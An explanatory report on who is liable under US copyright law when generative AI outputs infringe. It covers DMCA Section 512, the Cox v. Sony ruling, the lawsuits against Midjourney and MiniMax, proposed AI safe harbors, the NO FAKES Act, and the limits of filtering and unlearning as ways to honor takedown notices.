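# Should generative AI providers get a DMCA-style safe harbor for infringing outputs?

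## Who is liable in the United States when an AI output infringes?

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 United States statute, shields online services from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. If someone uploads a pirated film to a video site, the site owes the studio no damages, as long as it takes the film down when the studio complains and meets some other conditions. Lawyers call this kind of rule a safe harbor.

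Generative AI services produce text, images, music, video or code in response to a user's request (the prompt). The result (the output) sometimes comes very close to a protected work, such as a film character or a passage from a novel. In such a case, the model made the material at the user's request, and there is usually no pirated upload. Whether the company that offers the service (the provider) should still get protection like a video site's is a policy question, and it is hard to judge without knowing what liability providers face today. Under current US law, a lot depends on whether the provider merely stored a user's picture or made it.

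### The Section 512(c) bargain

Section 512 contains four safe harbors, for four kinds of activity. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, an official guide, lists them: carrying internet traffic, caching it, hosting material for users, and linking to material elsewhere. Section 512(c) is the one for hosts. Its main conditions are these:

1. The material is on the host's system at the direction of a user.
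2. The host does not know that the material infringes. Awareness of facts that make infringement apparent, or "red flag" knowledge, counts as knowing. A host that does find out keeps its protection if it removes the material quickly.
3. The host gets no direct financial benefit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
4. When a rightsholder (the owner of a copyright, such as a studio or a publisher) sends a proper notice, the host promptly removes the material or disables access to it.
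5. The host has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and applies it.

In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, law professor Ochoa (2026) explains that courts have read some of these conditions leniently. Knowledge means knowledge of specific infringing items. Knowing generally that a site is full of pirated material is not enough, because the statute does not require hosts to monitor. The "right and ability to control" must also mean more than the power to delete a file. Otherwise, any host able to take down files, as the fourth condition requires, would fail the third. On repeat infringers, the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Safe Harbor Provisions for Online Service Providers* cites a 2018 appeals court decision, *Ventura Content v. Motherless*, for the view that a termination policy need only work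 a reasonable amount of the time.

In the notice, the rightsholder identifies the work and the infringing material, says where to find that material, states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and swears under penalty of perjury to being entitled to act. The host removes the material and notifies the user who posted it. The user can send a counter-notice, which includes consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and the host then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the rightsholder has sued. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in either document can owe damages. This process is much cheaper than litigation. As the U.S. Copyright Office points out, a rightsholder needs neither a lawyer nor a copyright registration to send a notice, whereas a lawsuit over a US work requires registration first.

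In exchange, the host owes no money for its users' infringement, and a court can order only limited steps such as disabling access or closing an account. Participation is voluntary. A host that ignores notices loses the safe harbor, but the rightsholder still has to prove infringement under the ordinary rules.

### Three kinds of infringement

Under ordinary copyright rules, a company can be liable for infringement in three ways. Direct infringement means making, distributing or displaying an unauthorized copy oneself, and it requires neither knowledge nor intent. Contributory infringement is liability for someone else's copying, and since March 2026 it has required an intent that the service be used to infringe. Vicarious infringement is liability for someone else's copying when the company has the right and ability to supervise that copying and a direct financial interest in it, even if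 the company doesn't know about it.

In 2026, a court dismissed a separate inducement claim because it considered inducement only a way of proving the intent behind contributory infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026). Lawyers do sometimes speak of inducement as though it were a fourth kind of liability.

Damages can be enormous because a jury can award statutory damages for each work infringed, in place of measured losses. In the case against the internet provider Cox, jurors awarded slightly under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or about $1 billion. The provider of an image model that can draw thousands of characters could in principle face a similar total. Such a total may be harder to reach in practice, though, because outputs differ from the originals and from each other. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts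 Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) suggests that plaintiffs will probably have to litigate each alleged infringement separately.

### One picture, two acts

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a famous cartoon character riding a bicycle. The model generates the picture on the provider's servers, and the service sends it to the user's screen. The user saves it, and it then appears in a public gallery that anyone can search. The image company Midjourney runs a gallery roughly like this, called Explore.

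A provider that hosts a gallery of users' saved images looks a lot like a video site. The user chose to save the image, and the rightsholder can identify it by its web address in a notice. The provider can then delete the file and tell the user, who can object. If the provider was unaware that the particular image was there, and if it closes the accounts of repeat infringers, Section 512(c) may well cover the stored copy. A provider that published every output automatically would have a weaker case, because it is less clear that the user directed the storage.

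Generating the picture is different, because nothing was in storage yet and the first copy came from the provider's own model. None of the four activities that Section 512 protects seems to fit. A conduit has to pass material along without modifying its content, a cache holds a temporary copy of something another party put online, and a search tool refers people to other sites. A host stores what its users give it, but this user provided only a sentence. *Appendix I to DMCA 2020*, a post on the blog *The Illusion of More*, argues that the infringing material must come from users and that an operator that supplies it is not protected. The blog advocates strong copyright, but its reading agrees with the Copyright Office's description of Section 512 as protection against liability for "the actions of their users."

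The takedown procedure is also less effective against AI generators, because it removes only one copy at one location. Even on ordinary websites, a work can still be visible after a successful notice because another copy is posted elsewhere on the site. With a generator, the next user can type the same prompt and get a new picture, and no one can report that picture's address before it exists.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. Bloomberg Law asked several of them in September 2025 whether the safe harbor should cover companies like Midjourney and found no consensus. Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment attorney, made the same distinction as in the example above: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work." Randall McCarthy, another attorney, thought it too early to call an output an infringement because the user may still change it, just as a painter isn't guilty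 of infringing before finishing the painting. McCarthy's argument is about whether anyone has infringed, so it would help a provider even without a safe harbor, but it is weaker for a finished picture already in a public gallery.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

A provider used to risk liability for contributory infringement even if it never made a copy itself. For about fifty years, federal appeals courts held that someone who knows of infringement and materially contributes to it is liable. The Supreme Court ended that rule on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

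In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices reporting that its subscribers were sharing music files. Cox's thirteen-strike policy began with polite requests. Over two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. An appeals court had already ruled in 2018 that Cox's handling of repeat infringers was too weak to qualify for the safe harbor, so Cox had to defend itself under ordinary copyright law, and a jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The appeals court later threw out the jury's finding of vicarious liability but upheld its finding of contributory liability.

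All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, limited contributory liability to providers that intend people to infringe with their service. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, by encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is "tailored to infringement," meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that customers infringe and doing little about it is not enough to prove intent.

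Ochoa thinks the majority overlooked a difference between selling a product and running a service. The precedent the majority relied on concerned a video recorder, whose maker loses touch with the buyer at the moment of sale. A service has a continuing relationship with its customers and can learn which of them infringe. This difference seems to matter even more for an AI provider, whose computers receive every prompt and produce every output. But under the majority's rule, such contact with users doesn't by itself create contributory liability.

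Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence." If a service faces no realistic risk of secondary liability, it has little reason to meet Section 512's conditions. The majority answered that the DMCA only creates defenses and never made anyone liable. That reading of the statute is sound, but it does not really address Sotomayor's worry about incentives.

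The Cox decision was mostly good news for AI companies. *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the provider of a general-purpose AI tool with real lawful uses should not be contributorily liable merely because some users extract infringing outputs from it. The firm adds that marketing, internal messages and product design could still be used to prove intent.

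The effects showed within months in the suits that newspapers, authors and others have brought against OpenAI in New York. The New York Times gave up its contributory claim against OpenAI after OpenAI asked for judgment on it, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* reported. Judge Sidney Stein then dismissed the "material contribution" claims of the Times and the Daily News against both OpenAI and Microsoft with prejudice, which means the papers cannot bring them again. Stein also refused to let the two papers add new contributory theories against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. He dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's active contributory claim with prejudice too, but dismissed without prejudice its claims about a group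 of newer models, including GPT-5, which had been on hold.

MiniMax, a Chinese company, fared worse when Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued it over Hailuo AI, a service that makes images and short videos. On May 22, 2026, a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, the contributory infringement claim survived because the court treated MiniMax's alleged marketing as an affirmative step to induce infringement. The studios said MiniMax had advertised Hailuo on social media with pictures of their characters, paid Instagram users to do the same, and sold the product as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket."

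Two other early rulings, described by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), suggest other ways companies could still be liable under the new rule. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors accused the chip company of giving its customers scripts whose only purpose was to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA replied that its software toolkit as a whole was a general-purpose product. The judge considered the scripts alone and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. An AI provider that builds one feature around copying could face the same problem, even if the rest of its product is lawful. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, decided six days after *Cox*, a photographer said that he had sent over a hundred takedown notices and that Twitter had ignored them all. The court let the claim proceed, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage its infringing customers.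 That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Justice Thomas's statement that knowledge plus inaction is not enough, and other judges may not follow it.

Midjourney is now testing the point in court. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, Warner Bros. followed that September, and a court in Los Angeles later joined the cases. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing mainly that the studios allege no affirmative encouragement to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered that Midjourney misreads *Cox*, which leaves open claims of intentional promotion, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. The motion was still pending before Judge John Kronstadt in mid-October, according to *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)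 from PayAuthors, which tracks AI copyright suits. The comparison with MiniMax may matter a good deal. In its first response to the suit, Midjourney had already complained that the studios gave no examples of the marketing they alleged.

### Who made the picture?

*Cox* concerned contributory infringement, and its rule on intent does not help a company that made the copy itself. Direct infringement is therefore now the main legal risk for a general-purpose service that advertises carefully. Such a claim depends on whether the user or the provider committed the act that counts as making the copy, which courts call volitional conduct. If the user did, the user infringed directly and the provider faces at most secondary liability, which *Cox* has made hard to prove. A provider that committed the act itself is liable whether or not it knew about the infringement.

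An image generator falls somewhere between a library that keeps a coin-operated photocopier and an illustrator who takes commissions. The illustrator's customer says what the picture should show, but nobody would say the customer drew it. The user of an image generator picks the subject and presses the button, and the model supplies nearly everything in the image.

Midjourney (2025), in its answer to the complaint, calls its platform an instrument for user expression that helps create images "only at the direction of its users," often through a long process of trial and revision. That description would make the platform more like a photocopier. The studios' strongest point against this view is probably their allegation that Hailuo's outputs often contained costumes, accessories and background details "beyond what was specified in the prompt." If a user types a character's name and gets back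 the correct cape, emblem and city skyline, the protected detail came from the model.

So far the direct claims have survived. The MiniMax court let the direct claim proceed along with the contributory one, relying partly on sample images that the studios' lawyers had generated. In New York, Judge Stein refused in October 2025 to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that Stein relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, which were similar enough to the originals for the claim to proceed. At this early stage, judges take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and the defendants can still argue that the user made the copy or that the output was fair use, which permits some unauthorized copying for purposes such as criticism and commentary.

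Vicarious liability probably deserves more attention than it gets. The Supreme Court did not address it in *Cox*. The appeals court had found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and there was no evidence that the chance to infringe attracted them. Midjourney looks more exposed. It admits that it has the right and ability to moderate prompts, that it already blocks nudity and some violence, and that it has taken no measures specific to the studios' works. It also admits that premium subscribers get more generations and that its revenue passed $200 million in 2023. But it denies that users come to the service to infringe or to make the studios' characters. If the studios can prove that users do, they could probably meet the financial half of the test. The same proof would count against Midjourney under the third condition of Section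 512(c).

### "Plaintiffs could have—and should have"

Midjourney also pleads Section 512 as a defense and argues that the studios should have used the DMCA procedure in its terms of service, by identifying the specific images they object to and the addresses where those images appear. The users who made the images could then have replied. Midjourney says that it cannot tell whether an image infringes without a notice and some information about how the image is used, because people have lawful reasons to draw famous characters, such as fan art and satire. Disney did write to Midjourney in December 2024, and Universal wrote just before the suit. Midjourney admits that it answered neither letter before the studios sued.

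This argument is reasonable for the images on Explore, which have addresses, so a notice would have let Midjourney remove them one at a time. It is much weaker against the claim that Midjourney infringes by generating the images, where the company's own description of its technology works against it. To rebut the idea that its model stores copies, Midjourney says that the model retrieves nothing and that "a new image is synthesized from scratch" for each prompt. That may help Midjourney on other issues in the case, but an image that the provider's model synthesized from scratch is hard to describe as material that a user stored.

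### Indemnities

A vendor can also take on some of this risk by contract through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover a customer's legal costs and damages. If a studio sues an advertising agency for using a generated image in a campaign, and an indemnity applies, the AI vendor pays the agency's costs and damages, subject to the contract's conditions and up to its limit.

The indemnity binds only the vendor and the customer. The studio can still sue either of them, and the indemnity gives the vendor no new defense. If anything, the vendor is worse off, since it may now have to pay for its customer's infringement as well as its own. The indemnity also gives the studio no right to have the image removed and requires nobody to act on the studio's notices. Section 512(c), by contrast, gives a rightsholder a notice-and-takedown procedure in return for the damages it gives up.

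## What safe harbors have been proposed, and who supports or opposes them?

Congress wrote Section 512 for companies that carry, store or link to other people's material. Protecting a provider for what its own model generates would probably require a new rule, and scholars have outlined two. AI companies have more often argued that users should be liable for the outputs they prompt, which would protect providers without requiring anything of them. The closest pending bill in Congress, the NO FAKES Act, has safe harbors for AI tools and websites, but it covers people's voices and faces, not copyright.

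### Takedown as filtering

Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, considered what a takedown notice could mean for a company that runs a generative model. There is usually no lasting file to delete, because the model generates material on demand. Retraining the model without the work could be extremely expensive, and methods for removing a single item's influence from a trained model were still experimental. They thought the most likely kind of takedown was an output filter, which is software that checks a prompt or a generated result and blocks it if it resembles protected material.

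In practice, a studio would send a notice about a character, and the provider would then block pictures that resembled it too closely. Unlike an ordinary takedown, the notice would also cover pictures that nobody had generated yet. Complying would be harder, because the software would have to measure resemblance instead of finding a file at a known address.

Henderson and colleagues doubted that a provider could count on Section 512 even if it did all this. They pointed to the retailer Williams-Sonoma's suit against Amazon, whose algorithms had selected copyrighted material to show on its site. The court refused to dismiss the case because it was not convinced that a user had directed the storage of that material. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a company whose model generates a picture seems even less like a passive host than one whose software selects an existing picture. A website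 that merely hosts models uploaded by its users would have a better claim to protection.

Henderson and colleagues suggested that policymakers either clarify that the DMCA applies to generative models or write a more suitable safe harbor. The protection would cover infringing outputs that slip past a company's strong safeguards. Even a careful developer can't rule those out, since people upload works they don't own to databases labeled as free to use, and fair use is hard to predict. The safe harbor would have to consider the strength of the safeguards, so that a company couldn't get immunity with a token filter. The proposal left open how strong they must be and who would decide.

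They also warned against filters that block parodies, facts and short quotations used for commentary. Critics have accused YouTube's automatic copyright filter of ignoring fair use, and a safe harbor could easily make this problem worse. A provider that loses its immunity for blocking too little, but faces no penalty for blocking too much, will overblock. YouTube users can at least see that their video is gone and object, but a user whose prompt fails may never learn why.

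### The "AI harbour"

The fuller design comes from Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, an article in the *Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice*. Lin and Guan argue that Section 512 assumes a passive intermediary, whereas a generative system produces its outputs on the fly, and several companies may have had a hand in the result. They would give immunity to each company that does its own part:

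- **Data suppliers**, which provide the training material, would disclose where it came from.
- **Developers**, which train the models, would curate their datasets, watermark outputs and reduce memorization, the storing of training material in a model's weights strongly enough that the model can reproduce it.
- **Deployers**, which offer the models to users, would filter outputs, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers.

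Congress would add a new section to the copyright statute, and a new "AI Division" within the Copyright Office would run the system. The division would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards that industry helps to write. This is a large departure from the DMCA, under which a host needs no approval. The host registers an agent to receive notices and follows the rules, and a court checks its compliance only if someone sues.

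The division of duties is probably the best part of the design. A small company that builds a greeting-card app on a rented model can't change what the model has memorized, but it can block prompts and answer complaints, and those would be its only duties. A company that trains its own model and also offers it to the public would presumably have both sets of duties.

Other parts look weaker. A watermark can show that a picture came from an AI model, but it doesn't change whether the picture is a copy. The auditors would have to test products that change every few months. If every company in the chain is certified and an output still infringes, the rightsholder may be able to sue only the user, who may be anonymous or unable to pay. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make that more likely because users can run them without the filter.

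An academic proposal for a Chinese AI law recommended strengthening the safe harbor for generative AI providers, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*.

### What AI companies have asked for

In August 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office opened a study of AI with a public notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). The Office received more than 9,000 comments, according to *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023) by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. Google argued in its comment that when a user prompts a system into producing an infringing output, the user should be liable, because the user's conduct caused the infringement.

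If courts accepted this argument, a provider would face only secondary liability, which *Cox* has narrowed. It would get most of the benefit of a safe harbor without having to filter outputs or respond to notices. A company that expects to win that argument has little reason to ask Congress for immunity that comes with conditions, which may be why developers ask for a safe harbor less often. Even Midjourney, which both blames its users and pleads Section 512, is relying on the existing statute.

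The strength of the user-liability argument depends largely on what the user did. Henderson and colleagues write that if a user uploads a copyrighted photograph and asks for it in another style, the service resembles photo-editing software, and liability more likely rests with the user. If the user only types a request and a copyrighted image comes back, they write, liability may fall more on the company, especially if it profits from distributing the image. A company also can't settle the matter with its terms of service. The file-sharing service LimeWire made users tick a box promising not to infringe, but a court did not consider that a meaningful effort to prevent infringement.

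Some commenters wanted neither a safe harbor nor a new kind of liability. Authors Alliance (2023), a group of authors that favors wide access to creative work, told the Copyright Office that the existing test of "substantial similarity" can handle the rare outputs that closely match a protected work. A court can use that test to decide whether an output infringes, but not whether the user or the provider should be liable.

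### The rightsholders' case

Rightsholders' groups answered the technology companies in a second round of comments that December. The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) called the idea that copyright hinders innovation "nonsense". The Copyright Alliance (2023), which campaigns for copyright owners, complained that technology companies analyzed only training and ignored model outputs that serve the same purpose as the works the model learned from.

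The Copyright Alliance made this point about fair use, but it also matters for a safe harbor. Unlike a video site, which doesn't pick its users' uploads, an AI provider chose the training data or accepted someone else's choice, its computers make the copy, and it charges for the service. Rightsholders can fairly ask why it should get protection meant for businesses that store what their users upload.

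They also have a practical objection. Notice and takedown already leaves creators to search the internet for copies and report them one by one. An illustrator can at least find a pirated print on a shopping site. If a model imitates the same print for a thousand users, the illustrator will never see most of the results because they appear on private screens, so a safe harbor that depended on notices of particular outputs would give the illustrator almost no protection.

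One reply is that users steer the outputs, which is true of someone who tries dozens of prompts to get around a filter. Henderson and colleagues note that extracting protected material often takes some effort. The reply is much less convincing when a short prompt returns an image of a famous character. A safe harbor could distinguish these cases, for instance by protecting a provider only when the user deliberately defeated its safeguards.

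The better reply is that immunity can be conditional on preventing infringement. The "AI harbour" would require filters, dataset curation and audits, none of which a rightsholder can demand under Section 512. This would address much of the complaint about burdens, because the provider would do most of the searching. The complaint about fairness would remain, since the provider would still keep its subscription revenue and the creator would still give up damages.

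Whether that is a good trade for creators depends on how courts rule in the lawsuits over direct infringement. If they hold that the provider makes the copy, rightsholders can sue for damages and negotiate for filters from a strong position, so they would have little reason to accept a safe harbor. If they hold that the user makes the copy, rightsholders would find a conditional safe harbor much more attractive, but providers would have little need for one.

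### What the Copyright Office has said

The Copyright Office advises Congress, so its view would carry weight. In a 2020 study of Section 512, it concluded that the system had come to favor online services too much over rightsholders. It thought courts had been too lenient about, among other things, what counts as knowledge of infringement and repeat-infringer policies. It recommended that Congress adjust the statute rather than replace it. The study predates current AI services, but because the Office found the existing safe harbors too generous, it seems unlikely to support extending them to AI companies without stricter conditions.

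The Office has since published three reports on AI. In the July 2024 report, it recommended a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. The law would include a safe harbor for online services that remove unauthorized replicas after notice. So the Office accepts notice and takedown for some AI-generated material, at least where a website is hosting it.

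In its January 2025 report on whether AI outputs can be copyrighted, the Copyright Office promised that a later part would discuss who should bear liability for infringement. The third part, on training, came out in May 2025 and covers the training activities that may infringe, fair use and licensing, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. The Office did write that safeguards against infringing outputs can strengthen a developer's fair use defense. That gives developers a reason to install filters, but it is not a safe harbor, because fair use depends on several factors that a court weighs only after someone has sued.

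The Office has therefore not yet explained how it would divide liability for outputs between users and providers. Jenner & Block called the training report the culmination of the series, so the promised discussion may never come. In February 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page still listed a pre-publication version of the training report. The Office promised a final version and expected no substantive changes.

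### The NO FAKES Act

Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act in May 2026. It would give every person a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A singer could use it against a fake recording of their voice. The right would not cover cartoon characters or a novelist's prose reproduced by a chatbot.

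Under the version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) that the Judiciary Committee reported in June, the right would last for life and at least ten years after death, and heirs who kept using the voice or likeness publicly could renew it for up to 70 years. Making an unauthorized replica available to the public would violate the right, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentaries and parody. Labeling the replica as AI-made would not be a defense.

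**Makers of AI tools** would not be liable for other people's replicas merely because they offer a tool that can make them. They would lose this protection if they designed the tool mainly to imitate specific people without permission, if the tool has little other commercial use, or if they market it for such imitation. An app that advertises fake songs by a named singer would lose protection, while a general-purpose voice or video model would normally keep it. These tests are close to the ones the Supreme Court used in *Cox* for contributory copyright infringement.

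A general-purpose toolmaker wouldn't have to filter outputs or respond to notices to keep this shield. In that respect, the bill is more favorable to AI companies than either scholarly proposal. If Congress added the same shield to copyright law, a careful company could offer an image model with no safeguards against copying.

**Hosts** would have more duties. After a valid notice, a website would have to remove the replica as soon as feasible and notify both sides. Sites built mainly around user uploads would also have to remove matching copies that users uploaded later. This "staydown" duty goes beyond the DMCA, but it relies on digital fingerprints, which identify particular pieces of material. A new fake of the same singer would have a different fingerprint, so someone would have to send another notice. An AI company that ran a public gallery might count as a host for the images in it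 while keeping the toolmaker's protection for its model.

The person who posted the material could send a counter-notice, as under the DMCA, but would have to sign it in front of a notary. The host could then restore the material after at least 14 days unless the other side had sued, but would not have to. This process is burdensome for someone who posted a thirty-second parody. To deter bad notices, the bill would make anyone who knowingly misrepresented the facts owe at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. The same penalty would apply to false counter-notices.

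The damages a host owes would depend heavily on whether it tried to follow the procedure. A host that made a good-faith effort but still broke the law would owe at least $25,000 per work. One that made no such effort could owe up to $750,000 per work, or more if the actual losses and profits were higher. An individual would owe at least $5,000 per work. A similar approach could suit copyright. A provider with good filters could owe modest, predictable damages for the outputs they missed, and creators would still get some money.

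The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18. Its supporters include Hollywood, the record industry and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026), and the RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) reaffirmed the record labels' strong support. The shield for general-purpose tools may help explain the technology firms' backing. Open-internet groups criticized earlier drafts for giving users no formal way to contest a removal, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The sponsors added the counter-notice this year.

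The Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt still raised concerns about free speech at the committee meeting, according to the consultancy Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. On September 30, Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). His objection alone was enough because the sponsors were trying to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Senate leaders could schedule an ordinary vote instead, but if the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

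## Can a trained model honor a takedown notice?

Both scholarly proposals for a safe harbor depend on a provider being able to respond effectively when a rightsholder complains. A video site can delete the file. An AI provider has several ways to make infringing outputs rarer, but none reliably stops a model from reproducing a particular work, and some also block a lot of lawful material.

### A notice about pictures that don't exist yet

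*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) compares the notice a host receives to "a roadmap," because it leads to a file that already exists. A notice to a generative service is about future outputs, each of which may resemble the work in a different way. One user's picture might copy a film character's costume, while another's recreates a shot from the trailer.

So they expect notices to identify works rather than particular outputs. Some rightsholders would probably give the provider whole catalogs to block, as some already do with YouTube's copyright filter.

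They also thought that courts might create a notice system for AI without waiting for Congress. Since *Cox*, courts largely can't do this by holding providers indirectly liable for infringements they know about, but two other options remain. A court could make a provider's fair use defense depend on reasonable precautions, including responding to notices. It could also find the provider liable and order it to prevent the infringements it knows about. A company that disobeys such an order risks escalating fines for contempt, so the judge would need to know what the company can realistically do.

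### Blocking prompts

The cheapest measure is to check the user's prompt before the model runs. If a studio sends a notice about a character, the provider adds the character's name and some typical descriptions to a list, and the service refuses or rewrites matching prompts. Checking a prompt costs very little, and a refusal saves the cost of generating the image.

The weakness is that a prompt doesn't reliably predict the output. *AMCR* (2025), a paper on copyright risks in image generation, notes that seemingly generic instructions can still produce protected elements. Someone who asks for a superhero may get a famous one without meaning to. Lawful prompts are also commonly mistaken for infringing ones, because a newspaper cartoonist, for example, may have a lawful reason to name the character.

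Services already differ widely in how much they refuse. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) measured refusal rates across categories of intellectual property and types of prompt. The rates ranged from 0% to 40% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1, from 0% to 31% for Runway's Gen-4 Image, and from 4% to 66% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, because some of the refused requests may be lawful, and the rates don't measure how many of the delivered images infringed. But the spread suggests that how much a service blocks is partly a business decision, which a safe harbor could influence.

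### Filtering outputs

An output filter checks what the model generates, so it can catch a famous character that the user never named. The provider needs a collection of reference works and a way to measure resemblance, and has to compare every output against the collection.

For text and code, the software can look for matching strings. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offers a filter that compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. If it finds a match, Copilot proposes something else. Lee and colleagues point out that a match of 149 characters would get through, although it might be long enough to raise copyright concerns. A much shorter limit would presumably catch more copying, but it would also flag routine code that many programmers write the same way.

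Social networks use perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures similar digital fingerprints. This works well for detecting slightly altered copies of a known picture, but it is less useful against a generator, which can draw the same character in a new pose.

More flexible methods also have problems. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) reports that AI models used as judges flag too many non-infringing images, while numerical measures of the distance between two images miss some obvious infringements. The researchers relied on human evaluators instead, but that would not work for a service that generates millions of images a day.

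*Uncertain Boundaries*, a survey by Dzuong, Wang and Zhang (2024), describes an older and apparently better result. An image-matching system by Kim and colleagues correctly identified 88.7% of infringing images, and a verification step cut its false positive rate from 91.8% to 2.8%. Whether 2.8% is low enough depends on how rare infringement is.

A hypothetical service makes 10 million images a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) infringe. Its filter catches 95% of the infringing images and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

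| | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Infringing images | 9,500 | 500 |
| Lawful images | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

More than 90% of the blocked images are lawful, even though the filter is right about 99% of the time. To block no more lawful images than infringing ones, it could wrongly block only about one lawful image in 1,050. At the error rates of Kim and colleagues' system, the same service would miss 1,130 infringing images and block almost 280,000 lawful ones.

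A wrongly blocked output is usually less serious than a wrongly deleted video because the user can often change the prompt and try again, though that is little help to a satirist who needs the blocked character.

Better software would lower these error rates, but some errors come from facts the image doesn't show, such as how the user will use it, as Midjourney points out in its defense. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, reflects this by setting different rules for different settings, including a parody-friendly creative assistant, a stock photo service and a platform for fan conventions. A general-purpose provider serves users in all of these settings and often can't tell which one applies.

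Licenses raise a similar problem. A toy company with the studio's permission may want to generate an image that would infringe if made without permission. The filter has no information about the license, although the provider could keep a list of approved customers.

Copyright protects an illustrator's particular drawings but not their style, so a filter strict enough to catch every redrawn character will also catch lawful pictures that merely look related. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the test for similarity differs between federal appeals courts and can depend partly on how an ordinary observer responds. A filter has to predict that response from a numerical score.

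### Retraining without the work

Filters don't change the model, so it retains anything it has memorized. Memorization varies a lot from work to work. In experiments that Lemley and Cooper describe, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, but the same procedure failed to reproduce Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which Meta had also trained on. Estimates of the share of training data that language models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the method of measurement.

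The surest way to remove a work from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain. The developer can easily find the file by searching the dataset and delete it, but retraining can take months and cost millions of dollars. Lee and colleagues consider it often infeasible to retrain a model just to remove infringing works, and "completely unworkable" to do so for every new notice.

A more practical rule would require developers to leave the work out of their next model's training data, since they train new models regularly. The rightsholder would wait months for that model, and the developer would have to filter the current model's outputs in the meantime.

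Even retraining a model without the studio's files may not stop it from drawing a famous character, because the character also appears in fan art, reviews and advertisements all over the internet. The studio would have to identify those pictures too, and many of them may be lawful.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer reproduces given material. One common method reverses the usual training step, so that the model becomes less likely to produce a passage instead of more likely. Further training on other material is meant to preserve the model's general abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining the model from scratch. But *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) explains that exact removal isn't possible in large language models, so all unlearning methods for them are approximate.

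Unlearning methods also look better in standard tests than in ordinary use. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Most tests of unlearning always use the most probable one, which gives the same answer every time. Real services usually choose partly at random, so less likely answers come up too.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had been through various unlearning methods. The researchers drew many random answers to each question about the supposedly forgotten material and scored the most revealing one. They used three standard benchmarks, which cover question-and-answer pairs, news articles and hazardous knowledge. In almost every setting, leakage rose sharply as they drew more answers. Once a model happened to produce the first revealing word, it tended to produce the rest with high confidence.

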